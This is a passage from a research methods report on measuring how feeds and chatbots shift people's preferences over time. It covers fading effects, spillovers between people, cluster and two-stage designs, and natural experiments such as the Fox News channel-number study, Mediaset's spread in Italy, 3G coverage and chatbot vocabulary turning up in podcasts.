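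Three weeks are too few to tell quick fading from slow in practice, although weekly measurements can in principle reveal *r*. In the model, the effect rises by *br* in the second week and by *br*² in the third, so dividing the third week's increase by the second's gives *r*. If the effect after one week were 0.10 SD, it would reach 0.24 SD by the third week with *r* at 0.8 and 0.29 SD with *r* at 0.98. Before adjusting for earlier answers, the trial, with about 350 people in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 SD or more. It therefore could not distinguish these two paths, even though the long-run effect would be ten times as large with *r* at 0.98.

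Following people after exposure ends would give a clearer estimate of how much of the change fades. Teng and colleagues say their follow-up of about two weeks can't show whether changes in moral judgment would persist, grow or weaken over months or years. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they found. Such a test would need groups that have different numbers of conversations, and surveys that continue for months after the last conversation.

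### When the product changes during the trial

The longer a trial runs, the more likely the company is to change the product partway through. In the British persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which apparently differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. In a year-long trial that began in autumn 2024, participants could have used a much more persuasive chatbot in the second half, under the same name.

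If the chatbot is updated during the study, random assignment still ensures a fair comparison between the exposed group and the control group. But the result is an average over several versions, and researchers can no longer infer from a growing effect that influence is accumulating. Suppose half of the effect fades each week, so that it levels off at 0.010 SD, and then an update makes the chatbot 40% more influential. The effect would rise to 0.014 SD. Researchers who measured it only before the update and at the end might mistake the increase for slow accumulation.

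An update to the chatbot can also hide accumulation. With a weekly addition *b* of 0.005 SD and *r* at 0.98, the effect reaches about 0.10 SD after six months and should keep growing towards 0.25 SD. If an update then cut *b* to 0.002 SD, the effect would stay at about 0.10 SD. It would appear to have stopped growing on its own, although the original chatbot would eventually have moved people more than twice as far.

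Researchers could avoid changes to the product during a study by keeping participants on one version, if the company still offered it, but they would then be studying a product that most people had stopped using. Outsiders can rarely keep a feed on one version, as the dispute over Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 showed.

A staggered start would separate the two explanations better. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups: one would start using the chatbot immediately, one after six months and one not at all. After a year, both exposed groups would have used the same versions for the previous six months, so any difference between them would be the remaining effect of the first group's extra six months. If half the effect fades each week, there would be almost no difference. If 98% survives each week and the updates don't change the chatbot's influence, the difference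 would be about 0.06 SD, which a trial with 4,300 people in each group could detect. The main obstacle would be persuading thousands of people to accept their assigned group for a year. Natural experiments don't require this and can study several years of exposure.

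## Effects that spread from person to person

Even a trial that follows people for years can miss most of the change in a population, because people influence each other. If a feed changes what a man's friends prefer and they persuade him, the feed has affected him even though the trial kept him off it.

### The assumption behind individual randomization

Researchers who assign people to groups one at a time usually assume that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference. The assumption is reasonable in a trial of headache pills, because one patient's pill does nothing for another's headache, but it fails for vaccines, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect her classmates.

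Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines two effects of quitting social media that can differ when there is interference. In this report's terms, and averaged over the population, they are

direct effect = outcome if only this person quits − outcome if nobody quits,

total effect = outcome if everyone quits − outcome if nobody quits.

A trial that scatters a few thousand participants across a country can accurately estimate something close to the direct effect. Meta's 2020 experiments were of this kind, since they assigned users individually. The direct effect is useful to someone deciding whether to quit, but it is a mistake to treat it as the total effect, which is what matters for population-level drift.

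### How a feed affects people who don't use it

The simplest route is conversation. In one of Felton's examples, a teenager quits social media, but her friends keep showing posts to her when they meet. Friends also pass on opinions without mentioning the source.

Norms can spread without anyone passing on a post or an argument. Suppose a feed full of videos about ambitious careers leads most people in an office to admire colleagues who work at weekends. A new employee who has never seen the videos may start to want that admiration.

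Institutions adapt too. Felton suggests that if people share negative news more than positive news, newspapers may publish more negative news, which people who have quit social media will also read. Politicians could likewise adopt whatever language a feed rewards and use it in speeches that everyone hears. Trials can hardly measure these effects, because newspapers and parties won't change what they publish or say when a few thousand people log off.

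A recommender can also spread effects between people who have never met. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a system that pools data across users can let one group's behaviour influence what another group sees. This effect may be small where the ranking depends mainly on each user's own history.

### When a trial finds a fifth of the effect

Suppose a person's own exposure to a feed moves her preferences by 0.02 SD, and exposing all her contacts moves them by another 0.08 SD. These invented figures illustrate how much the two effects can differ.

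| | No contacts exposed | All contacts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Not exposed herself** | 0 | 0.08 SD |
| **Exposed herself** | 0.02 SD | 0.10 SD |

Researchers now pay her to leave a platform that nearly everyone she knows still uses. She moves from the bottom right of the table to the top right, so the trial measures an effect of 0.02 SD. If the platform didn't exist, she would be at the top left, so the total effect is 0.10 SD.

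The trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect 0.02 SD reliably without adjusting for participants' earlier answers. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, even though the platform had shifted the whole population by 0.10 SD, five times as much. Nobody knows the real multiplier, but if spillovers also multiplied effects by five in the like-minded trial on Facebook, a direct effect on affective polarization just below the trial's detection limit of 0.019 SD would mean a total effect of almost 0.10 SD.

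### When individual effects cancel out

Spillovers can also make the total effect smaller than the direct one. Suppose seeing an activist's posts makes people 0.05 SD more favourable to a tax cut, but hearing all their friends repeat his slogans irritates them and makes them 0.05 SD less favourable. A trial that exposes one person would find a shift of 0.05 SD. When everyone is exposed, the two effects cancel and average opinion doesn't change. Effects on different people can also cancel. In the model by Lanzetti and colleagues, users' opinions changed a lot but the overall distribution stayed the same.

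A test of Facebook's job listings overstated the treatment's effect because treated users changed the control group's results. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the test, which showed jobs with few applicants more prominently to some users. The team counted applications to jobs that had none so far. Treated users often applied to these jobs first, so later applications from the control group no longer counted. This lowered the control group's score and made the difference between the groups too large.

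### Randomizing whole communities

One remedy is to assign everyone in a connected group to the same condition. Felton compares two imaginary trials in high schools. In the first, researchers choose one student from each school and randomly decide whether to ask her to quit social media. In the second, they ask every student in some schools to quit and nobody in the others. If students influence only their schoolmates, the second trial measures the total effect of quitting. With the figures above, the estimated effect would be 0.02 SD in the first trial and 0.10 SD in the second.

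On a social network, researchers can build the groups from records of who interacts with whom. An algorithm finds clusters of people with many ties to each other and few to outsiders, and the researchers assign each cluster to one version of the feed. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) tested this method in simulations. The method reduced the bias from interference most when people's contacts also knew each other and when social influence was strong.

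### Varying the share of people exposed

A two-stage design separates the direct effect from the spillover effect, whereas randomizing whole communities gives only the total. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) credits the framework to the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran, who published it in 2008, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains how it applies to vaccines.

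1. Researchers divide the population into communities with few ties between them.
2. They randomly assign each community a share of people to expose, such as 20% or 80%.
3. Within each community, they randomly choose which people make up that share.
4. They measure everyone's preferences, including those of people who were not exposed.

The earlier figures predict these shifts if each person's contacts live in her community and are exposed at the same rate as everyone else there.

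| Share of community exposed | People not exposed | People exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 SD | 0.036 SD |
| 80% | 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 SD | 0.084 SD |

Comparing exposed and unexposed people within a community gives the direct effect, 0.02 SD. Comparing unexposed people across the two kinds of community gives 0.064 − 0.016, or 0.048 SD. That difference comes from raising the exposed share by 60 percentage points, so raising it from zero to 100% would give 0.048 / 0.6, or 0.08 SD. Adding the direct effect brings the total to 0.10 SD.

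The last steps assume that the effect of contacts grows linearly with the share of the community exposed. If a norm instead changed all at once when half of a community was exposed, the comparison would give the full 0.08 SD, and dividing by 0.6 would wrongly raise it to 0.13 SD. If the norm changed only above 90%, the comparison would find no effect. Thresholds like these are plausible. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulation in which navigation apps could increase travel times and emissions once enough drivers used them. Researchers can check for a threshold by including more levels of exposure, such as 0%, 50% and 100%.

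The design also usually assumes that only the number of people exposed matters, not who they are. This is doubtful on social media. On Facebook in 2020, for example, a few very active users spread much of the misinformation. Exposing users like these could have a larger effect than exposing the same number of people who rarely post.

### Fewer independent units, and leaks between them

Assigning communities makes a trial much less precise, because people in the same community tend to resemble each other. If researchers survey *m* people in each community, they need more participants by a factor of about

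1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike members of a community are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 people per community and ρ at only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take around 35,000 people in 35 communities, compared with about 3,100 people assigned individually.

Surveying more people in the same communities hardly helps. With ρ at 0.01, a community provides at most as much information as 100 unrelated people. To detect the 0.048 SD difference in the two-stage example, researchers would need nearly 70 communities at each of the two levels, however many residents they surveyed. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that even vaccine researchers rarely run two-stage trials.

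Leaks are the other main cost. Few communities are closed, so people in the control group still have contacts who are exposed. If a share *q* of each person's contacts belongs to her own cluster, a cluster trial in the worked example finds

0.02 + 0.08 × *q*.

In a Facebook trial that Karrer and colleagues describe, *q* was about 40%. At that value, the estimate from the example trial would be 0.052 SD, about half the total effect. Larger clusters would contain more of the ties between people, but there would be fewer clusters to compare.

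Karrer and colleagues' trial shows how serious leaks can be. Facebook tested a new way of replying to stories, which are short-lived posts, by assigning some users individually and others in clusters. In both parts of the trial, people with the new design sent 24% fewer emoji replies. The individual part showed no detectable change in the emoji replies that story creators received, because creators got replies from viewers with both the old and new designs. The cluster part showed a fall of 6.4%. Every reply sent is also received, so giving everyone the new design should have cut replies received by about 24% too. The cluster trial therefore captured roughly a quarter of the total effect.

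Running the two parts side by side lets researchers detect interference from a gap between their results. The trial measured replies, which Facebook records automatically, but to measure preferences, researchers would have to survey people in every cluster. Consent would also be a problem, since changing a whole cluster's feed affects many people who never volunteered for a study.

Outsiders usually can't draw such clusters without the platform's help, because they don't know who is connected to whom. Meta refused to give that information to the academics on one of the 2020 papers. The clusters may also be unrepresentative. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), on experiments at LinkedIn, reports that keeping clusters separate tends to leave an unusual sample of the people who create posts.

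### Political adverts in Mexican towns

Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles by using geography, as Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues did in *Mass Political Information on Social Media* to measure political spillovers in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. They worked with Borde Político, a non-partisan group that bought Facebook adverts in the last week of the campaign. The adverts were 26-second videos about how much of a federal grant the viewer's local government had misspent, according to auditors.

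The researchers randomly assigned municipalities to have none, 20% or 80% of their adults targeted with adverts. They divided each municipality into areas of similar population and randomly chose which areas to target. Official results for 124 municipalities showed how each area voted, so the study did not depend on surveys.

Where auditors had found little or no misspending, the adverts helped the party in office.

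| Share of municipality targeted | Gain in targeted areas | Gain in untargeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2–3 percentage points | Negligible |
| 80% | 7–8 percentage points | Almost as large as in targeted areas |

These gains are relative to municipalities with no adverts. Enríquez and colleagues call the gain in targeted areas a direct effect, but it includes the influence of other people who saw the adverts. Researchers who compared only neighbouring areas inside the heavily targeted municipalities would have found little difference, and might have concluded that the adverts did not work.

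The gains are surprisingly large for adverts that only about 15% of targeted adults watched for three seconds or more. If nobody else had changed their vote, around half of those viewers would have had to switch to the governing party to produce them. Enríquez and colleagues think most of the effect spread through contact between voters, and the effect was larger in municipalities where more residents were Facebook friends with each other. They found no sign that politicians or the media had reacted, although the campaign lasted only a week, which left little time for a reaction.

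There are reasons to be cautious about this result. It covers only the better-governed half of the municipalities, roughly 20 in each of the three groups, and the researchers had not set the cutoff between good and bad audits in advance. Adverts about worse audits had no significant effect. An earlier trial in Benin, which Enríquez and colleagues discuss, reached a much smaller share of voters and found that wider coverage did not strengthen the effect of information about politicians' performance.

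The study also measured votes, which may have changed only because people learned how their mayor had spent the money. The study is good evidence that social media can have political effects well beyond the people it reaches, but weaker evidence that changes in what people want spread the same way.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

How much people value a platform can also depend on what everyone else does. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on leaving for four weeks in each of three situations.

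| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while other students stay | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| Leaving while other participants are also asked to leave | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| All participants at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on their campus. When asked why they still used it, these students most often cited fear of missing out.

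The choices could have real consequences. In an earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants thought this had about a 45% chance of happening for Instagram. The researchers also asked about map apps, which people can avoid without feeling left out. Students wanted those to exist, so a general dislike of technology companies can't easily explain the results.

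This is strong evidence that quitting a platform by yourself is different from quitting when everyone else does. A student in an ordinary deactivation trial loses touch with friends who are still on the platform, which would not happen if those friends had quit too. But the participants were college students, and the experiment measured how much they valued two apps, not their politics or other preferences.

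Researchers could easily mistake social pressure for preference drift. Suppose the average student would have had to be paid $20 to give up TikTok in 2020 and would have to be paid $55 now. She may enjoy it no more than before but have more friends using it. Asking whether she would like everyone to leave TikTok would help distinguish social pressure from a change in preferences.

### Chatbots may leave nobody unexposed

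Felton suggests that cluster trials could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. Researchers might give chatbots to every pupil in some schools, or to all the staff of some companies, and compare these schools and companies with others without them. Such a trial would capture what people pass on to classmates and colleagues, which the two-week trial that blocked AI assistants could not.

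A trial that kept whole towns off chatbots would still miss any influence that reaches towns both with and without them. Someone who has never used a chatbot may read news stories, adverts and emails that one helped to write. In the worked example, suppose 0.03 of the 0.08 SD spillover came through text that circulates nationally and the rest through local contacts. The trial would find 0.07 SD, because the towns without chatbots would also have shifted by 0.03 SD. If most of the influence came through national media, users and non-users could look nearly the same even though chatbots had changed both.

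Another difficulty is that a single model's lean can push millions of users the same way, whereas newspaper columnists lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out. Users may then reinforce the shift by talking to each other. For example, two colleagues who each asked the same chatbot about a pay dispute may take their agreement as independent confirmation, although both opinions came from the chatbot.

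Researchers could do without an unexposed group by comparing two versions of a model. A company could give one version to half of a country's towns and a version with a different slant to the rest, then survey both chatbot users and non-users in each town. The trial would show how much the difference in slant matters, including its local spillovers, but not how preferences would have developed without chatbots. It would also need the company's cooperation, and some text from each version would still reach the other towns. Regional rollouts might offer a comparison without a company's help, as long as some places still have few users.

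### Simulations of feedback between people and AI

Effects can also spread through the AI system itself. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a loop in which people's choices train a recommender, which then influences their next choices. Most of what researchers know about how this loop behaves comes from mathematical models and simulations.

In one theoretical model, a recommender that predicts users' choices perfectly makes their interests narrow quickly. Adding randomness to users' choices, or giving the system more items to recommend, slows the narrowing. In another study's simulation of police patrols, software sent officers each day to the districts where it predicted the most crime. The officers found more crime there because they were there to see it, and the software then sent them back. Over time, the simulated crime figures no longer resembled the historical ones. A feed could make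 a similar error if it counted clicks on videos it had promoted as evidence of what users already wanted.

These simulations show that feedback can magnify a small initial difference under particular assumptions, but not how much it has changed anyone's preferences. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data usually record what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models. They call for studies that record the recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining in every cycle of the feedback loop. The exposure histories that researchers can now request under European law could supply the recommendations.

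## Natural experiments over years

When a new technology reaches some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to what people there want, researchers can compare those places years later. This lets them study much longer exposure than a trial allows, since no trial could keep half of a country's towns off television for five years. Because they compare whole towns or regions, their estimates also include some of the influence people have on their neighbours.

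### Comparing changes across places

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in the north of a country in 2024 but not in the south. Pollsters ask people in both regions, before and after the launch, whether they would give up some pay for a shorter working week.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North (chatbot from 2024)** | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| **South (no chatbot)** | 35% | 39% | +4 points |

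The seven-point gap in 2025 overstates the chatbot's effect, because the north was already five points ahead. The north's six-point rise overstates it too, because support also rose in the south. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

(46 − 40) − (39 − 35) = 2 points.

This is the chatbot's effect only if support in the north would also have risen by four points without it. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether support changed by similar amounts in both regions before 2024. If it did, the assumption is more credible, although a boom in the northern economy in 2024 could still make the trends diverge. The method also assumes that the launch in the north doesn't affect opinion in the south.

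Another bias can arise when places adopt at different times. Suppose the chatbot reaches the south in 2026, and each year of exposure raises support by two points. That year, support rises by two points in the south, but also by two more in the north, which already had the chatbot. A researcher who compares the south with the north for that year will find no effect. If the effect in the north were speeding up, the estimate would even be negative. Standard regressions mix such comparisons with sound ones, so they can hide the steady build-up that slow drift would produce. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new adopters only with places that have not adopted yet, but this is no longer possible once every place has adopted.

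### Channel numbers as an instrument

An instrument is something that changes people's exposure but affects their preferences in no other way. In a trial, random assignment is the instrument. Outside trials, researchers have to find one that already exists.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the channel number of Fox News, a conservative American news channel, as a natural experiment. People flicking through channels often start at a low number and tend to stop near where they started, so more of them watch Fox News when it is channel 25 than when it is channel 65. The channel's number in each area depended largely on when the local cable company upgraded its equipment and made deals with new channels in the 1990s.

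Moving Fox News down by one standard deviation in channel number raised viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week. Among voters whose viewing changed as a result, it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. Dividing one effect by the other, much as in the 2020 Facebook trial, gives the effect per unit of exposure:

effect on votes / effect on viewing = 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 points per weekly minute,

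or 7.2 points for an extra hour a week. Cable line-ups changed little from year to year, so people in areas with a low channel number had probably watched slightly more Fox News for several years. The 0.3 points therefore probably reflects long exposure and not a single week's viewing.

Martin and Yurukoglu checked whether cable companies had given Fox News low channel numbers in places where people already liked it. They looked at satellite subscribers, who all had the same national line-up. If local taste explained the channel numbers, satellite subscribers should also have watched more Fox News where its cable number was low, but they didn't. The channel numbers were also unrelated to how areas had voted in 1996.

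Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which slanted news changes viewers' ideology, which in turn changes what they watch. According to the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. These figures are much less certain than the 0.3 points because they are extrapolated from a few minutes of viewing to the whole channel and depend on the model's assumptions about how ideology changes. The evidence is also weaker within counties, where the link between channel number and votes was significant only at the 10% level.

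Channel numbers also let researchers compare people with more and less exposure to Fox News after almost every cable subscriber had the channel, because its position in the line-up still varied. An earlier study by DellaVigna and Kaplan had compared places with and without Fox News in 2000, but Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the places in its comparison group actually had the channel. Within a few years, so few subscribers lacked it that this comparison was no longer possible.

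### Early access to Berlusconi's television

In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi assembled a commercial television network, later named Mediaset, from local Italian stations. Its signal reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared how municipalities with early and late access voted over the following decades. The study relied on hills and other terrain that blocked the signal in some places but not in others nearby.

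Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. His party, Forza Italia, did about one percentage point better in municipalities that had received Mediaset before 1985. The gap lasted for five elections, until 2008, almost 25 years after the difference in access began. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same municipalities gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology.

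Mediaset's channels reached some people earlier than others, as in the staggered start proposed earlier for chatbot trials. Everyone eventually received the channels, so the one-point gap is the effect of only a few extra years. An effect that simply faded could hardly explain this gap, because even if 98% of the effect remained from one week to the next, only about 3% of any gap at the end of 1990 would have been left by the election in March 1994.

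Durante and colleagues found much larger effects, close to 10 points, in two groups of viewers, with a different explanation for each. People who first had access to Mediaset's channels before they were ten scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. They may have been more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. People who were 55 or older became attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced pro-Berlusconi news programmes in 1991.

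If the explanation for older viewers is right, the result doesn't prove that preferences persist by themselves, because these viewers kept a habit that brought them new political messages each day. The explanation for children fits a lasting change better, but the initial change may have been in their skills rather than their preferences.

Places with good reception may also have differed in some unmeasured way, such as ease of travel to the nearest city. But signal strength was unrelated to earlier election results, and the estimates were almost the same in municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people, where broadcasters had little reason to seek coverage. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that a medium can affect votes long after the difference in access has ended.

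### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones, which helped social media grow. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) linked the spread of 3G between 2008 and 2017 to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries. Over the decade, 39% of the population in an average region gained coverage. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If the effect grows in proportion to coverage, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points.

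The main analysis compares regions that gained coverage at different times, so it could suffer from the bias described above. But Guriev and colleagues also looked at sharp jumps in coverage and found a similarly sized drop in government approval, with no decline beforehand. They used lightning as an instrument too. Frequent strikes cause power surges that make networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy regions. Lightning could also hold back other technology or the local economy, which might affect confidence in government. However, approval did not fall with the spread of older 2G networks, which allowed little more than calls and texts.

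The results look more like a change in beliefs than in preferences. Confidence in government fell only in countries without internet censorship, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. We would expect this if people used their phones to find out how honest their governments were.

Changes in voting are harder to explain by information alone. Across 102 elections in 33 European democracies, the average expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their governments were corrupt, we might expect all opposition parties to benefit. Some voters may have come to want a different kind of politics, or populists may have been better at reaching people online. The study can't separate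 the effect of recommender feeds from the effects of everything else people did on their phones.

### Twitter's early users and later elections

Twitter became popular after the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, where an advertising campaign quadrupled its growth rate, according to VoxEU's *How Twitter affected 2016 presidential election*. Festival-goers kept using it at home and their friends joined, so some counties had more users for years afterwards. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses this difference as an instrument, comparing counties where followers of the festival's account joined Twitter in March 2007 with counties where such followers joined earlier.

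Having 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's vote share there by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020, nine and 13 years after the festival. Independents and moderates accounted for most of the shift. Fujiwara and colleagues also found that tweets about Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. In the 2023 trial on X, as Twitter is now called, the shift was to the right. But the platform had a new owner by then, and the trial tested the effect of the algorithm rather than the number of users.

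The counties with more early Twitter users had voted much like the others in elections going back to 1924. Twitter had no detectable effect on votes for Congress, even in 2016 and 2020. These checks make it unlikely that the counties were simply becoming more liberal. They can't rule out that people in those counties disliked Trump in particular, for reasons unrelated to Twitter, since no earlier election could have revealed that.

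The result for Congress also suggests that Twitter more likely changed people's opinion of one candidate than the policies they wanted. If it had changed which policies people wanted, Republicans running for Congress should have lost votes too.

Twitter replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016. This fits the county results of Fujiwara and colleagues, who detected effects in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections but not in earlier ones. However, Trump also first ran for president in 2016, so researchers can't tell from the timing whether the ranking mattered. To study the ranked feed separately, they would need to compare people who used Twitter equally often but received the new feed at different times. They would probably need the company's records to identify these people.

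### Breaks and delays in access to AI

On 31 March 2023, Italy's authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable but short-lived fall in output after the ban. Italians seem to have recovered quickly because they found ways around it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimated that the share of searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 percentage points higher that working week than it would have been without the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the weekly activity and skills acquired by software developers in Italy with those of developers in France and Portugal.

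These studies measured work, not preferences, and the ban would be a poor test of preference drift anyway. People who bypassed the block would dilute the estimated effect, as noncompliance does in a trial. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, which left little time for it to change what people wanted.

A delayed launch gives a cleaner comparison, because people can't easily use a website feature that hasn't launched in their country. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions, and it reached Australia 11 weeks after its full launch in the United States, Britain and Canada. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to petitions from these countries. Before the tool arrived, petitions in Australia had followed trends parallel to those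 in the other three countries.

Access to the tool lengthened the median petition from 110 words to about 164. It also raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. But petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a first comment.

Changes in what people petition for might reflect changes in what they want. Corpus and colleagues studied how people wrote petitions but did not measure whether they asked for different things. They estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions from people who had access to it. If those petitions had made milder demands, researchers would still have had to ask the petitioners whether they wanted less or had just accepted the tool's draft.

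Other interruptions could answer narrower questions. An outage could show whether people who happen to face a choice without a chatbot choose differently, but it lasts only hours, which is too short for preferences to drift back. A change of default model is more promising because it can last for months. Researchers could survey users of the updated chatbot and users of a rival before and after the change. They would also need a record of both chatbots' answers to know which preferences the update might have affected.

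### How people spoke after ChatGPT

When a technology reaches everyone at once, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. The best-developed example for chatbots is word choice. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" unusually often. A writer may paste these words from a chatbot, but someone who uses them in an unscripted conversation has probably adopted them.

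In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in podcasts, and they later extended their data to April 2026. They used software to select 824,634 episodes with spontaneous conversation. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

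In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22 to 63%). The estimated rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample. In sports podcasts, use fell slightly. Among the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found no such change.

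Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. A study that ended in May 2024 would have missed this reversal. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Around the time "delve" peaked, OpenAI gave free users a newer model, and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues think both contributed to the fall, as speakers avoided a word that might make them sound like a machine. If so, this is an observed case of the counteracting responses that Anvari and colleagues expect to limit small effects.

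Other studies have looked for the same pattern in different recordings. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more chatbot-style words in talks at machine learning conferences, although speakers often prepare such talks in writing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words of unscripted podcasts from before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency.

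That second podcast study supports the general finding but not every part of it. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it was so rare that the change was not significant. "Crucial", another word that chatbots overuse, became significantly less common. Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. They compared only two periods, so they can't tell a sudden change from a trend that began before 2022.

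*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) follows selected words in news writing in ten languages from 2012 to 2024. A record this long can show whether a word was already spreading before chatbots became common, but journalists may have used chatbots to write some of the later articles.

In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues showed that a chatbot can cause this kind of change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time, and only 3% noticed the pattern.

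Together, the podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that chatbots have changed how some people speak. This makes it more plausible that chatbots could change what people want without them noticing, but it isn't direct evidence of preference drift. Unlike saying "mug" instead of "cup", a change in priorities may affect someone's job or family.

### Why chatbots leave few comparison groups

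Mediaset took about five years to expand its reach from half of Italy's population to nearly all of it. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release. Such rapid adoption leaves little time to compare similar places with different exposure. At the illustrative drift of 0.05 SD a year used earlier, an 11-week delay like Australia's would produce a difference of about 0.011 SD. A survey would need around 140,000 people in each group to detect it, even before accounting for similarities among people in the same country.

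Comparison groups can also disappear during a study. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to all its users, no ChatGPT users were left without it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) therefore compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used only Gemini, Google's chatbot. ChatGPT use rose, with no detectable fall in ordinary web searches. This comparison was reasonable for studying one feature, but it couldn't show how AI in general had changed people's preferences, because both groups already used AI. People who avoid AI altogether are not a good comparison group either, since their reasons for avoiding it may be linked to what they want from life.

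Another option is to compare topics instead of people. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums whose questions a chatbot can answer directly with other forums. After ChatGPT launched, monthly posts in the first group rose by 5.1% relative to the second, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier studies found falls of 8.3% in Reddit advice forums and 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, so the choice of forums can evidently change the result. This kind of comparison would also miss any effect that was the same on every topic, such as a general loss of interest in asking strangers for help.

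The Fox News study suggests a way to study chatbots after nearly everyone has access. Some phones and laptops open an AI assistant at the press of a button, while on others people have to look for one. Researchers could compare employees or pupils who have to use whatever device their employer or school provides. Comparing people who bought their own phones would not work, because their tastes may have influenced the purchase. If employers or schools chose devices based only on price or an old contract, the choice could serve as an instrument for how much people use AI. Researchers would still have to measure people's preferences before the devices arrived and again several years later.

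## Panel surveys, generations and long-term trends

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the long-running General Social Survey (GSS) dropped the question. Some supporters of the law may have changed their minds, while others died and younger people with different views took their place. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to ask how a population's opinions change. The same question would arise if people in 2040 wanted different things from people in 2020. Feeds and chatbots could have changed adults' minds or influenced children before any survey reached them.

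### Fresh samples and repeated interviews

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. This tracks the whole population, including people who have just become adults, but only a panel can show which individuals changed.

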